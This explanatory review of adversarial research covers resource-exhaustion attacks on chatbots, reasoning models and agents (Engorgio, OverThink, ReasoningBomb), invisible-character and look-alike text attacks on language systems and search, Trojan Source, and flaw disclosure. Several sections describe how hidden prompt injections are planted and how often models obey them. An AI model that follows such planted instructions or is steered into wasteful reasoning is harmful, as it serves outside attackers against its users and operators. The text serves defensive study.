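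Gu and colleagues reported that an attacker who controlled 5 to 15 percent of the training updates could raise energy use in a chip simulator by up to 57 percent while changing accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points. Sponge images raised it by only 3 percent, because this attacker can change the network as well as the input. Cinà and colleagues concluded that cleaning up a poisoned model would be too expensive for most users. A later attack called SkipSponge alters a finished model and needs less than 1 percent of the training data, but it raised energy use by only 1.4 to 13.1 percent.

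The Cambridge team had worried about self-driving cars, and other researchers found weaknesses in the software around the image classifier. A car's vision system keeps track of every object it detects, so an attacker can slow it down by making it detect objects that aren't there. One such attack, SlowTrack, slowed the whole camera system by a factor of 28 on average. In a simulator, the car crashed about 95 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent under earlier attacks.

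Some results of this kind depend heavily on the set-up. Gu and colleagues re-examined four attacks on the step in which a detector discards duplicate boxes around the same object. When that step ran on a GPU, none of the attacks could produce enough boxes to delay it by even a tenth of a second. The original papers had not stated the settings that mattered most.

### Making chatbots ramble

The thirtyfold increases in translation came largely from long outputs, and later attacks on language models concentrated on making outputs longer. A 2022 attack called NMTSloth changed as little as one character of a sentence so that a translation model would produce its end marker later. This increased delays on an ordinary processor by 85 to 3,153 percent. Developers had left room for such long outputs, since 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models allowed 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a normal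 translation needs.

Chatbots needed a different method. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, used gradients to find prompts that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i(\text{end})$$

where $p_i(\text{end})$ is the probability that the model will stop after token $i$, and $S$ is the maximum length. To get around the lack of gradients for text, they let each position in the prompt hold a weighted mixture of all possible tokens. They adjusted the weights gradually and then picked the likeliest token for each position. A second term in the loss keeps the prompt and the answer consistent with what the model would normally write.

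Dong and colleagues tested Engorgio prompts on 13 open models and compared them with the Cambridge sponge examples. On a chatbot called Samantha, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, ordinary prompts produced 314 tokens on average, sponge examples 285 and Engorgio prompts 3,952. On Alpaca, with a limit of 1,024, the figures were 179, 834 and 954. Sponge examples therefore still work on some modern chatbots but not others. Dong and colleagues attribute this to differences in how newer models process their input and to randomness in how they choose each word.

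Randomness also weakens Engorgio. When the researchers raised the setting that controls it from 0.1 to 0.7, Samantha's average output fell from 944 tokens to 406, out of a possible 1,024. The attacker also needs the weights of the target or of a similar model. But on a rented cloud server running one of the chatbots, one attacker among ten users caused long waits for the others.

### Making reasoning models overthink

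Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are often hidden from the user, but the operator still pays for the tokens. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) attack these models through material they read during a task, such as a web page. The attacker hides a puzzle in the page, along with a pretext for solving it. One version told the model to slip the word "true" or "false" into its answer, depending on the puzzle's result. The user asks an ordinary question and gets a correct answer, so they have no reason to suspect anything.

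The puzzles that use the most tokens have many small steps that the model can check, so it keeps going back over its work. Simple sudokus took 21,080 tokens on average, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Most of the tests used Markov decision processes, exercises in calculating the value of a series of choices. In one case, adding a puzzle increased the reasoning tokens used on a question about the first human landing on Mars from 384 to 10,624.

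The largest increase in tokens, 46-fold, came from OpenAI's o1 on a set of easy reading questions. On other question sets, o1's increase was between 6-fold and 13-fold. The attack added a similar number of tokens in every case, between 6,400 and 7,300, but the ratio was highest on the easy questions because they normally needed only 160.

The attack also works on programs that write code when puzzles are hidden in the instruction files they read. Reasoning rose by 2.8 times for Anthropic's Claude Code, 4.3 times for OpenAI's Codex and 12.7 times for OpenCode, an open-source agent. All the finished programs still passed their tests. Newer models are not more resistant. Under attack, Claude 3.7 (February 2025) used about 1,700 reasoning tokens and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) used 3,900, at more than 16 times the price per token.

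An attacker can also send the prompts directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a model to write short, natural-looking questions that provoke very long reasoning. Waiting for each long answer would have made training too slow, so they used a small network to predict the length from the target's internal activations. Across ten models, the questions produced 6 to 7 times as many tokens as ordinary ones, and filters caught fewer than 2 percent of the questions. ReasoningBomb increased o1's reasoning by a factor of only about 1.1 when Kumar and colleagues compared it with their own attack.

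The same approach may work on robots. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes text placed in a robot's surroundings that makes its model reason for longer. The most effective examples combine a calculation, an ethical conflict and an instruction to reason step by step, while arbitrary text doesn't reliably work.

### Do limits on output and spending help?

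Nearly every service now limits how many tokens a model may produce, which is a version of the cut-off the Cambridge team proposed. This limits the damage one request can do. Under Engorgio, Samantha's output grew nearly 13 times with a limit of 4,096 tokens, but only about 4 times with a limit of 1,024. Gu and colleagues point out that how much the output grows in such attacks depends largely on the limit the operator chose.

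However, low limits have become harder to accept because a reasoning model may need tens of thousands of tokens for a difficult problem, and an agent may need more. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) found that its attack was much weaker against a version of Llama 3.1 with a limit of 8,192 tokens, but argued that strict limits make a service less useful and won't last as a defence. Liu and colleagues simulated a service with a higher limit of 32,000 tokens per response. When 10 percent of requests were malicious, those requests took up 64.3 percent of the computing time and roughly halved the number of legitimate requests the service could handle.

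An attack on an agent can also spread the waste over many steps. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) edits the descriptions of an agent's tools so that the agent makes a long series of unnecessary calls, each of which looks legitimate. Caps on tokens and calls reduced the worst-case waste, but the attack usually still succeeded by using up most of what the caps allowed.

Spending limits have a similar weakness, and many of them act late. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents going over budget, notes that common cost-tracking tools record the expense only after a call has finished. Its own system estimates the cost beforehand, but an attacker can write inputs that make the estimate wrong. Even when a limit works perfectly, an attacker can use up the budget and stop the service for everyone who shares it. Who pays for the extra tokens depends on the contract. Under a flat monthly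 subscription, the company running the service absorbs the cost, and users don't notice it.

Operators could instead try to remove the hidden puzzles. Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial and open-source filters, and none detected their puzzles. Asking another model to keep only the relevant parts of a page stopped puzzles written to fit the surrounding text, but it also removed useful information, so the share of correct answers fell from 60 to 30 percent. They suggest setting the amount of reasoning from the user's question alone, before the model reads anything an outsider could have altered. That would help against OverThink, but not against ReasoningBomb, where the attacker writes the question.

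## How can text that looks normal to a reader mislead a language system?

A language system processes the numbers a computer stores for text, and different numbers can produce the same shapes on a screen. An attacker can therefore change the system's input without changing what a person sees. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) used such changes, which they called imperceptible perturbations, to mislead translation systems, filters for abusive comments and other language systems.

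Most software stores text in Unicode, a standard that had 143,859 characters in 2021 and gives each one a number, called a code point. Fonts draw some of these characters identically. The Latin letter "a" is number 97, and the Russian letter that looks just like it is number 1072. Google Translate gave "PayPal" when the researchers asked it to translate "paypal" into Russian, but it gave the Russian word for "father" when they used the Russian "a" instead.

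Scammers had used similar tricks for years. In July 2000 somebody collected PayPal passwords through a fake site whose address had a capital "I" in place of the final "l". By 2018 spam filter engineers were discussing invisible characters. Luca Pajola and Mauro Conti of the University of Padua tried those characters on commercial language services in *Fall of Giants* (2021), two months before the Cambridge paper *Bad Characters* appeared. *Bad Characters* describes four ways to alter text, including invisible characters.

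### Four ways to change the code

- Invisible characters take up no space on the screen. Most of them exist for formatting, such as marking where a long word may break across two lines.
- Look-alike letters, or homoglyphs, are different characters with the same or nearly the same shape, like the Latin and Russian "a".
- Reordering controls change the direction in which software displays text. Writers need them when, say, an Arabic newspaper quotes an English phrase. An attacker can store some characters backwards and add controls that turn them round on the screen. In one of the paper's examples, the reader sees a request to send money to account 1234, but the French translation names account 4321.
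- Deletion controls, such as the backspace character, remove a neighbouring character from the display. The attacker adds a stray letter followed by a backspace. The reader sees neither, and the model receives both.

Boucher and colleagues give a procedure that uses reordering controls to produce $2^{n-1}$ versions of a string of $n$ characters, all of which look the same. For a ten-letter word, that is 512 versions. *Trojan Source*, a later paper from the group, uses the same controls to disguise program code. Deletions are less practical because most software doesn't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so the attacker usually has to send the text to the model directly.

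An invisible character can change how a model processes a word. A computer stores "father" as the numbers 102, 97, 116, 104, 101, 114, which a tokeniser will probably recognise and turn into one token. If someone adds a zero-width space, number 8203, after the third letter, the screen still shows "father", but the computer stores 102, 97, 116, 8203, 104, 101, 114. The tokeniser no longer finds the word in its vocabulary, and may produce "fat", then a special token for anything unknown, then "her".

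### Finding the most damaging change

These were black-box attacks. Without gradients to follow, the team used differential evolution, a relative of the genetic algorithm behind sponge examples. For a translation model $f$ and a sentence $x$, the program looks for the change $p$ that alters the translation most:

$$\max_p \; d\big(f(x),\, f(p(x))\big)$$

Here $d$ is the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. The attacker also sets a budget, the largest number of injections allowed. The search has four steps:

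1. The program makes 32 random candidates. Each one lists positions in the sentence and the characters to inject there.
2. For each candidate, the program builds a rival from three others, $a$, $b$ and $c$, by replacing some of the candidate's numbers with $a + F(b - c)$, where $F$ sets the size of the step.
3. It tries both on the model and keeps whichever does more damage.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to ten times and returns the best candidate.

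If $a$, $b$ and $c$ put an invisible character at positions 12, 20 and 14, and $F$ is 0.5, the rival puts it at position 15. The steps are large at first because the candidates are scattered, and they shrink as the candidates converge on a weak spot. The search takes a few hundred queries per sentence. On the team's equipment, it took about seven minutes for a translation and 18 seconds for an abusive comment.

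An attacker can minimise the distance between the model's output and a chosen answer, or maximise the model's running time.

### From one injection to five

The team tested five open models, published by Facebook, IBM and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and three commercial services from Google and Microsoft. The table shows how Facebook's English-to-French model handles one sentence, "And I think about my father", as the number of invisible characters rises. The BLEU score measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

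| Injections | BLEU | What the French translation means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | And I think about my father. |
| 1 | 19.3 | And I think that it's the end of the line for my father. |
| 2 | 12.4 | And I think that the worry about my body fat worries her. |
| 3 | 1.9 | One person's soul must not be confused with another person's soul. |
| 4 | 1.9 | "Parent", repeated many times around "I think that a" |
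| 5 | 0.9 | "And", repeated dozens of times |

The early mistakes reflect where the invisible characters split words. The first character splits "about" into "a" and "bout", which is French for "end". With two, the model seems to have treated "father" as "fat" and "her". With three, the translation is unrelated to the original. This example is a single sentence, but when the team attacked 500 sentences, scores also fell with every kind of change.

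The attacks also worked on IBM's toxicity classifier, which rated "You are a coward and a fool" 96.8 percent likely to be toxic, but only 8.2 percent after the team added a few deleted letters. Across 250 abusive comments, the attacks cut the classifier's performance by up to 75 percent. Another model, built to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, gave a 99.8 percent probability that "Oh, what a fool I feel!" contradicts "I am beyond proud". Adding five invisible characters reduced this to 0.3 percent.

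With five injections, attackers could also make the contradiction model give an answer they chose in up to 80.0 percent of cases. The model would have given the chosen answer a third of the time without an attack, because the team tried all three possible answers for each sentence, including the right one. When the attacker could see only the model's answers and not its probabilities, the success rate was still 79.6 percent, so a company gains little by hiding those probabilities. The paper also reports a success rate of up to 90.2 percent for a model that labels names, but the team counted an attack on that model as a success if even one word received the chosen label.

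One injection can take several characters, as a reordering needs ten control characters and a deletion needs two. The tests on commercial systems were small, with 20 sentences for each translation service and 50 comments for Google's Perspective, which scores toxicity. Still, sentences designed to mislead Google Translate also misled Microsoft's translator, and vice versa.

Invisible characters had no effect on three of the eight systems: IBM's classifier, the name labeller and a model that detects emotions. Boucher and colleagues thought these models' tokenisers probably ignored the characters. All eight systems were vulnerable to the other three kinds of change.

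The team also used this method to make sponge examples that look like ordinary sentences, which made translation take at least twice as long. The earlier sponge examples had a much larger effect, increasing energy use thirtyfold, but they were obvious gibberish.

Other researchers soon adopted the attack. TextAttack, a toolkit for testing language models, now includes it, and *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used it to hide evidence from automatic fact-checkers. The search often selected the names and main verbs in a document, which a fact-checker needs to match the document to a claim.

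### Cleaning the input

In his doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, Boucher (2024) treats the attacks on language models, search engines and program code as failures of one shared component, text encoding, so the natural place to fix them is before the text reaches the model. Boucher and colleagues recommended treating each kind of change differently. The software can delete invisible characters, carry out any deletions encoded in the text, and put reordered text into the order a reader would see.

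Look-alike letters are the hardest to deal with. The software needs a table that maps each unusual character to its common counterpart, and such a table is hard to compile because there are so many characters. The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of characters that people are likely to confuse. But a filter that uses these lists also has to check the surrounding letters, because turning every Russian "a" into a Latin one would damage ordinary Russian text.

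A filter that removes all invisible characters will also damage legitimate text that depends on them. Indic scripts use the zero-width joiner to control how letters combine, and many emoji are several characters held together by joiners. People who mix Arabic or Hebrew with English similarly rely on the direction controls.

Attackers can take advantage of these exceptions. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), which uses invisible characters to disguise who wrote a text, cites a developer's earlier finding that online platforms block most such characters but let two through, the joiner and its opposite, the non-joiner.

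### Reading the picture instead

A more general defence is to give the model the text as a person sees it. The software renders the text as an image, runs optical character recognition (OCR) on it, and passes the result to the model. Hidden characters don't show up in the image, so the OCR output omits them.

Boucher and colleagues tested OCR on the 500 sentences they had prepared for each kind of change. It stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reorderings and deletions, and most of those that used look-alike letters. It also lowered the translation score on ordinary text by 6.2 percent, because OCR sometimes misreads a clean image.

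Like the tests of the Taboo Trap, this test didn't include an adaptive attack, because the team had designed the sentences to mislead a model without OCR. Two years later the group attacked the OCR itself. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) added small accents and other marks to letters. Unicode has 256 "combining" marks, which attach to the preceding character. Readers can see these marks but tend to ignore them. The team used differential evolution again, with a limit of five marks per text.

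The table shows the effect on four systems. The first two are the Facebook translator and the IBM classifier from *Bad Characters*, each with Microsoft's OCR model, TrOCR, processing its input first. The third translates directly from images of text. The fourth, Google's CANINE, works on individual characters without a fixed vocabulary. Higher scores are better. chrF measures how closely a translation matches a human one by comparing short runs of letters.

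| System | Measure | Clean text | Up to five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR, then English to French | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| OCR, then toxic comment classifier | Percent correct | 87.6 | 31.8 |
| German to English from images | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| CANINE, answering questions | F1 score | 67.6 | 5.0 |

Two marks were enough to push the toxic comment classifier below 50 percent, which is what guessing would achieve.

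People handled the marked text much better than the classifier did. The team asked 194 Americans to judge whether 12 marked sentences were toxic. On the six that the classifier had got wrong, between 93.8 and 99.0 percent of people were right. The lowest score of the 12 was 80.4 percent, for "this band sucks anyways", perhaps because people disagreed about whether that is toxic. The survey shows that the marks left these short sentences readable. It doesn't compare the overall accuracy of people and machines, because the researchers chose half of the sentences for the classifier's failure on them.

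Boucher and colleagues acknowledge that the marks are no longer imperceptible. A human moderator would notice something odd about the text. The attack is more useful where no person checks each document. In one of their examples, a legal team prints its disclosure documents with small marks so that the other side can read the pages but can't search the scans.

Their main advice was to go back to cleaning the text, by stripping combining marks before drawing it. This does little harm to French or German, where the common accented letters have code points of their own, but more to writing that depends on combining marks. The filter they suggest covers all the marks used in the experiments but only 112 of the 256 marks overall, so a developer would need to extend it. The alternative is to train the OCR model on marked text, but the model might then learn to read text that people can't.

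### Search results for one copied word

A search engine matches the words in a query to the words on a page. If it compares the numbers that encode the characters, an ordinary query won't match a page with altered text, but a query altered in the same way will. In an early example from *Bad Characters*, a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same phrase with 250 invisible joiners added returned none.

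Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Big Brother*, showed how somebody could use this to spread disinformation. In their example, Eve builds several websites praising an unproven drug she wants to sell, alters the drug's name on all of them in the same invisible way, and posts the altered name on social media. Alice copies the name into a search engine. Only Eve's sites contain that exact sequence of characters, so they fill the first page of results, and Alice concludes that the drug is widely praised. If she types the name instead, she gets ordinary results.

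To test this, the team copied articles from Simple English Wikipedia to a new website in eight versions, one unaltered and seven each with a different change to the text. They spent a year trying to get Google to index the whole site, but some pages never appeared. The Google and Bing tests used 100 articles. The team ran Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine, on their own machines, so they could test it with all 224,219 articles. The table shows the share of altered pages that dropped out of the first results for an ordinary query.

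| Change to the page | Google | Bing | Elasticsearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Non-joiner | 1% | 98% | 99% |
| Joiner | 2% | 98% | 99% |
| Look-alike letters | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Reordering | 100% | 77% | 99% |

By this time Google handled the joiner and non-joiner correctly, but not the zero-width space. Unlike a translation model, a search engine can ignore these characters when it matches words and still show the page as its author wrote it, so text in languages that need them displays correctly.

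Eve's plan requires both hiding a page and having Alice's altered query bring it up. On Google, altered queries worked best with look-alike letters and reordering. On Bing, they found the matching pages about as often as ordinary queries found ordinary pages, or somewhat less often, though Bing had indexed few of the pages. On Elasticsearch, every change worked except the zero-width space.

The team also tried Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and Google's Bard, which cited web pages in their answers. Look-alike letters and reordering replaced 93 to 100 percent of the cited sources, and invisible characters replaced 18 to 37 percent. Grammarly's plagiarism checker missed all 50 famous quotations the team altered.

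These experiments show that the search engines could be misled, but they didn't measure how many people would copy a word instead of retyping it. Boucher and colleagues suggested that search engines warn users when a query contains hidden or suspicious characters, which would help even where the text is difficult to clean.

### Do newer models still make these mistakes?

Large language models cope much better with altered text than the models of 2021 did. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) added large numbers of invisible characters to text and found that LLMs were surprisingly robust. This is probably partly because many newer tokenisers can represent any character, if necessary by breaking it into bytes. A strange character then adds some odd tokens but doesn't turn a whole word into "unknown".

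Look-alike characters still sometimes mislead language models. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) substituted them into exam questions to stop students from getting answers from chatbots. The most popular models read many of the substitutes as the original characters, but the researchers still found some that people read easily and the models didn't recognise, including one for the digit 7.

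Older types of model remain vulnerable to look-alike characters. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of machine-written text based on RoBERTa, the model behind Facebook's contradiction classifier in *Bad Characters*. The detector caught every unaltered machine-written sample. When the researchers replaced 5 percent of the characters with look-alikes, about 15 per text, it missed 13 percent of the samples. When they replaced 20 percent of the characters, it missed 41 percent of the samples, and further substitutions made no difference.

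### Text that only the model can read

The 2021 attacks garbled a message that the reader could see. Newer models can process unusual characters, so later attacks add a second message that only the model can read. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that a model reads during a task.

The best-known method uses Unicode's "tag" characters, an obsolete set that mirrors the English keyboard and that almost no font displays. In 2024 the researcher Riley Goodside found that ChatGPT could read them. He showed that hidden text in a pasted message could make ChatGPT create an image, as described in *ASCII Smuggler Tool* on the security blog Embrace The Red. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* quotes the likely explanation, that the training data contained such characters. Researchers then found serious uses for the trick,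 including extracting personal data from Microsoft's Copilot.

Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, measured how often models follow instructions in such text. He added a hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer to each of 30 trivia questions, using either tag characters or a code made of zero-width characters. He tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In some tests the model could run Python programs, and in some the prompt pointed out the hidden text or explained how to decode it. The table averages the results over all these levels of help.

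| Model | Obeyed, without Python | Obeyed, with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

With Python, a model can write a short program to decode the text. When given both Python and hints, the most vulnerable models followed the encoded instructions 98 to 100 percent of the time. With Python alone, the models followed them between 0 and 11 percent of the time, and with neither, at most 1.1 percent. An attacker who can only plant text on a web page can't supply the hints, because that requires controlling part of the prompt, such as the description of a tool. Even a success rate of a few percent could be worthwhile, though, for an attacker who plants the text on thousands of pages.

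The models differed in which encodings they could read. When they had Python and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction written in tag characters, while GPT-5.2 followed almost none of these but about 70 percent of the instructions written in the zero-width code. Telling the models to ignore all previous instructions made Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 less likely to follow the hidden instructions, but Sonnet 4 more likely to.

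Text can be hidden without special characters. *PhantomLint* (2025) notes that many academic papers contain instructions to language models in white letters on a white page. Some studies reviewed in *CrackedPDFs* (2026) found that hidden text can change the scores models give when they review papers.

A harmless test from November 2026 suggests that a model may notice hidden text and still act on it. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five visible problems and a sixth hidden in the file. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway.

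### Who filters hidden text?

Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* reports that a few companies now deal with tag characters before the text reaches their models. But according to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*, tests by the security company FireTail found that Google's Gemini passed every invisible character straight to the model. Graves's results show that tag characters still reached Anthropic's models in early 2026. GPT-5.2's near-zero score on tag characters could come from a filter or, as he suggests, from how its tokeniser handles them.

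Graves recommends removing the tag characters and suspicious runs of zero-width characters, while leaving the joiners that Indic scripts and emoji need. The security company Trend Micro advises developers to filter documents before adding them to a model's knowledge base. Neither measure would catch white text on a white page. PhantomLint looks for differences between what a document shows and what a model would extract from it. It uses the idea behind the OCR defence to flag discrepancies, without requiring the model to read everything through OCR. Another approach is to limit what an agent can do after it reads text from a stranger.

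Stricter filters would also interfere with honest uses of invisible text. *Out of Sight* (2026) uses it to protect web pages from AI crawlers. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) proposes that teachers hide tag characters in an assignment to recognise answers copied from a chatbot. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) marks text to find out whether somebody later trains a model on it. Its researchers tested 235 control and formatting characters and found that 130 were invisible everywhere they tried them.

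The trick has also returned to spam, where the Cambridge team had found early examples. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, reported that criminals were using invisible characters to disguise words from Microsoft's email filters. A filter searching for "funding" finds only fragments of the word, though the victim sees it whole. Microsoft's detections rose from about 21,000 messages on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next day, according to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026). BugsToday's *Phishers Are Hiding Inside Text You Can't See* (2026) reports a peak of more than 2.37 million in a day, and says that other checks, such as those on links and the sender's reputation, still caught over 99 percent of the messages. If that rate held on the busiest day,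 up to about 24,000 got through.

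## What happened when the group reported these flaws to software makers?

The makers of programming tools and the makers of language models responded very differently to reports of almost the same flaw. Boucher and Anderson showed in *Trojan Source* that the reordering controls from *Bad Characters* can disguise program code as well as ordinary text, so that the program a reviewer reads differs from the one the computer runs. They told 19 companies and organisations, and nine promised a fix. The team had also told the makers of language models about *Bad Characters*, but more than two years later almost nothing had changed.

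The group used coordinated disclosure for Trojan Source, which means privately telling the makers of affected software about a flaw and giving them time to fix it before publishing.

### Code that reads one way and runs another

Programmers write code as text, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the processor. Many projects accept code from strangers, and their main safeguard is that somebody reads it first.

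Reordering controls scattered through code would normally cause an error. But a compiler skips comments, which are notes for human readers, and accepts almost any character inside a string, which is text that the program handles as data. An attacker can hide the controls in either place. Nesting them lets the attacker swap whole chunks of a line while keeping the letters of each chunk in order. The computer might store "abcdef" while the screen shows "defabc".

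One attack on the language C removes a security check:

1. The attacker puts the check, "if the user is an administrator", inside a comment, so the compiler skips it.
2. The next instruction, which should run only for administrators, now runs for everyone.
3. The attacker adds controls that make the comment appear to end before the check. The reviewer sees a check that works.

In a Python example, a function appears to take 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100. The word "return", which ends a function, looks like part of a comment, but Python executes it, so the function stops early and the balance stays at 100.

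The attack worked in all 12 languages that Boucher and Anderson tried: C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, assembly and Solidity. Only Solidity's compiler had any defence against reordering, and it missed some of the control characters. Look-alike letters also worked in ten of the languages. An attacker could write a function whose name looks exactly like "hashPassword" but contains a Russian letter, and have it leak each password before hashing it.

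An attacker without access to the final product can hide the controls in a free component that other programs include, or in a useful snippet posted on a help site, because the controls survive copying and pasting. To see whether anyone had tried this, GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, searched more than a billion changes made to public code in 2021. It found 7,444 with suspicious controls, in 2,096 files that were still public. Of those files, 98.8 percent were harmless. A few used the controls to make code harder to read, and in two cases organisations that had promised to keep the flaw secret were experimenting with it in public.

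### Ninety-nine days

Boucher and Anderson sent the first reports on 25 July 2021 and published on 1 November, 99 days later. All 19 organisations confirmed that they had received the report. Eleven had bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Five of these paid between $525 and $5,000 each, for a total of $11,232.

The table shows how the main toolmakers responded, according to Boucher's thesis.

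| Tool | Response |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Warns about reordering controls, but not look-alike or invisible characters |
| Bitbucket (code hosting) | Displays the controls as visible codes |
| GitLab (code hosting) | Displays the controls and highlights look-alike letters |
| Visual Studio Code (editor) | Displays the controls and highlights look-alike letters |
| Rust, GCC (compilers) | Flag the controls by default |
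| LLVM (compiler) | Added the check to a separate tool that programmers may choose to run |
| Julia (language) | Banned unclosed controls, though its makers had received no advance report |
| Python | Said a future version might deal with it |
| Java | Closed the report as "Not a Bug" |
| Go, C# | Made no commitment |

In *Talking Trojan* (2022), Boucher and Anderson treated the disclosure as a natural experiment. Because one flaw affected many products at once, they could compare commercial firms with non-profit projects, and firms that handled reports themselves with firms that outsourced the work.

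Five of the first 13 recipients used an outside company, HackerOne or Bugcrowd, to screen reports. The screeners often replied within hours and closed many reports as harmless. Their clients had given them lists of what to accept, which described familiar flaws that are easy to demonstrate. Boucher got further by asking for one of the client's full-time employees to look at the report. Two of the five firms that eventually paid had at first refused. But some companies that ran their own reporting desks also ignored the reports until the researchers wrote to people they already knew there.

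The companies also paid more attention once the flaws had CVEs, the identifiers that public catalogues give to known flaws. Boucher had hoped that one of the affected companies would issue a CVE. None did, so he asked MITRE, which issued two the same day without judging whether the flaws were real.

### Is it the compiler's job?

Oracle, which maintains Java, replied that the flaw lay in code written to confuse reviewers, and that the Java team doesn't make review tools. The makers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript, decided against a check because JavaScript has no separate compiling stage at which to raise an alarm, so a false alarm could break a program in use. LLVM's developers kept the check out of the compiler to avoid slowing it down.

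The programmer Russ Cox, who worked on Go, made the fullest case against the Cambridge proposal in *On "Trojan Source" Attacks* (2021). He argued that the trick was old, and pointed to examples in four languages dating from 2017 to 2020. He also argued that any editor that colours comments differently from code would reveal the trick in the paper's examples, and that a stranger who can get code accepted has subtler ways to do harm that are easier to deny. Fixing compilers would not be enough either, he said, because many other programs act on text files. Rust, for instance, had fixed its compiler but, as far as Cox could tell, not the tool that reads a project's settings. He wanted the fix made in editors and review tools, because each project has only a few of them.

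Boucher and Anderson agreed that editors and review sites should show the controls. They doubted that most programmers would notice odd colouring, and they wanted compilers changed as well, since C compilers already warn about a notoriously unsafe function. Cox is right that fixing compilers leaves other routes open, but that isn't a reason to leave this one open. His evidence that the trick was old also supports the case for publicity. The Go project received a public report of a similar trick, but no fix followed. Several widely used tools changed only after the Cambridge team set a publication date.

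### Who pays for the flaw?

Anderson had long worked on security economics, which explains security failures in terms of who has a reason to prevent them. A company has less reason to fix a flaw when the cost falls on others, a cost economists call an externality. If a disguised change in a free component lets thieves into a bank's systems, the bank and its customers suffer, while the compiler's maker loses little.

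Either the programming language or the editor could block Trojan Source, so language teams and editor makers could easily pass responsibility to each other by telling programmers to get a better editor or wait for a better compiler.

The researchers who find flaws also face poor incentives. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University runs a private message board where a researcher can tell many companies about a flaw at once. Boucher found it very useful, because answering 13 organisations separately had become a full-time job for several weeks. However, companies typically pay no bounty for a flaw reported this way. A researcher who wants the money therefore has an incentive to report to the paying companies one by one and tell everyone else later, which gives free projects less time to prepare. *Talking Trojan* calls this misalignment potentially dangerous. Boucher proposes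 that bounty programmes pay for shared reports too.

Commercial firms were more likely than non-profit projects to pay, but the evidence is weak, with a correlation of only 0.46 across 19 organisations.

### Why did the model makers do so little?

In late 2023 Boucher reported that Google Translate was the only language system from *Bad Characters* that seemed to have improved. It now coped with look-alike letters and invisible characters, though reordering still misled it. He suggested several reasons for the lack of change:

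- Retraining a large model takes time and money.
- People who build operating systems expect to issue urgent fixes, and data scientists don't.
- Newspapers covered Trojan Source much more than *Bad Characters*.
- Within a company, the security team and the machine learning team could each expect the other to deal with the problem.

Retraining can't explain much of the delay, because the team had proposed cleaning the text before it reaches the model. Ownership seems more important. A very large company often makes both the model and the products that rely on it, so it suffers more of the consequences of a flaw and should be keener to fix it, but Boucher found that this mostly didn't happen.

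The comparison with compilers isn't quite fair, though, because the toolmakers faced an agreed publication date, official flaw numbers and a lot of press coverage. For *Bad Characters*, the team only notified people it knew of at the companies. It didn't use the bounty programmes because it assumed they would reject flaws in models. Some of the model makers might have acted under the same pressure, as Microsoft had already cooperated with the group over sponge examples.

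### What AI companies accept now

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the published policies of 264 AI companies up to August 2025 and found that 36 percent had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws, though the figure was 48 percent among companies that make models. Companies whose policies don't mention AI flaws may still fix them, as the company behind Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, had done.

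The table shows how often the policies explicitly accepted or excluded various problems. Model extraction means copying a company's model, and jailbreaking means getting a model to break its safety rules.

| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
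| Excessive use of resources | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements ("hallucination") | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accept a report when it shows that an attacker can steal something or access something private. Microsoft's policy also covers inputs that reliably produce a "highly unexpected output", which would include much of what *Bad Characters* describes. The policies hardly mention excessive use of resources, the category that sponge examples would fall under.

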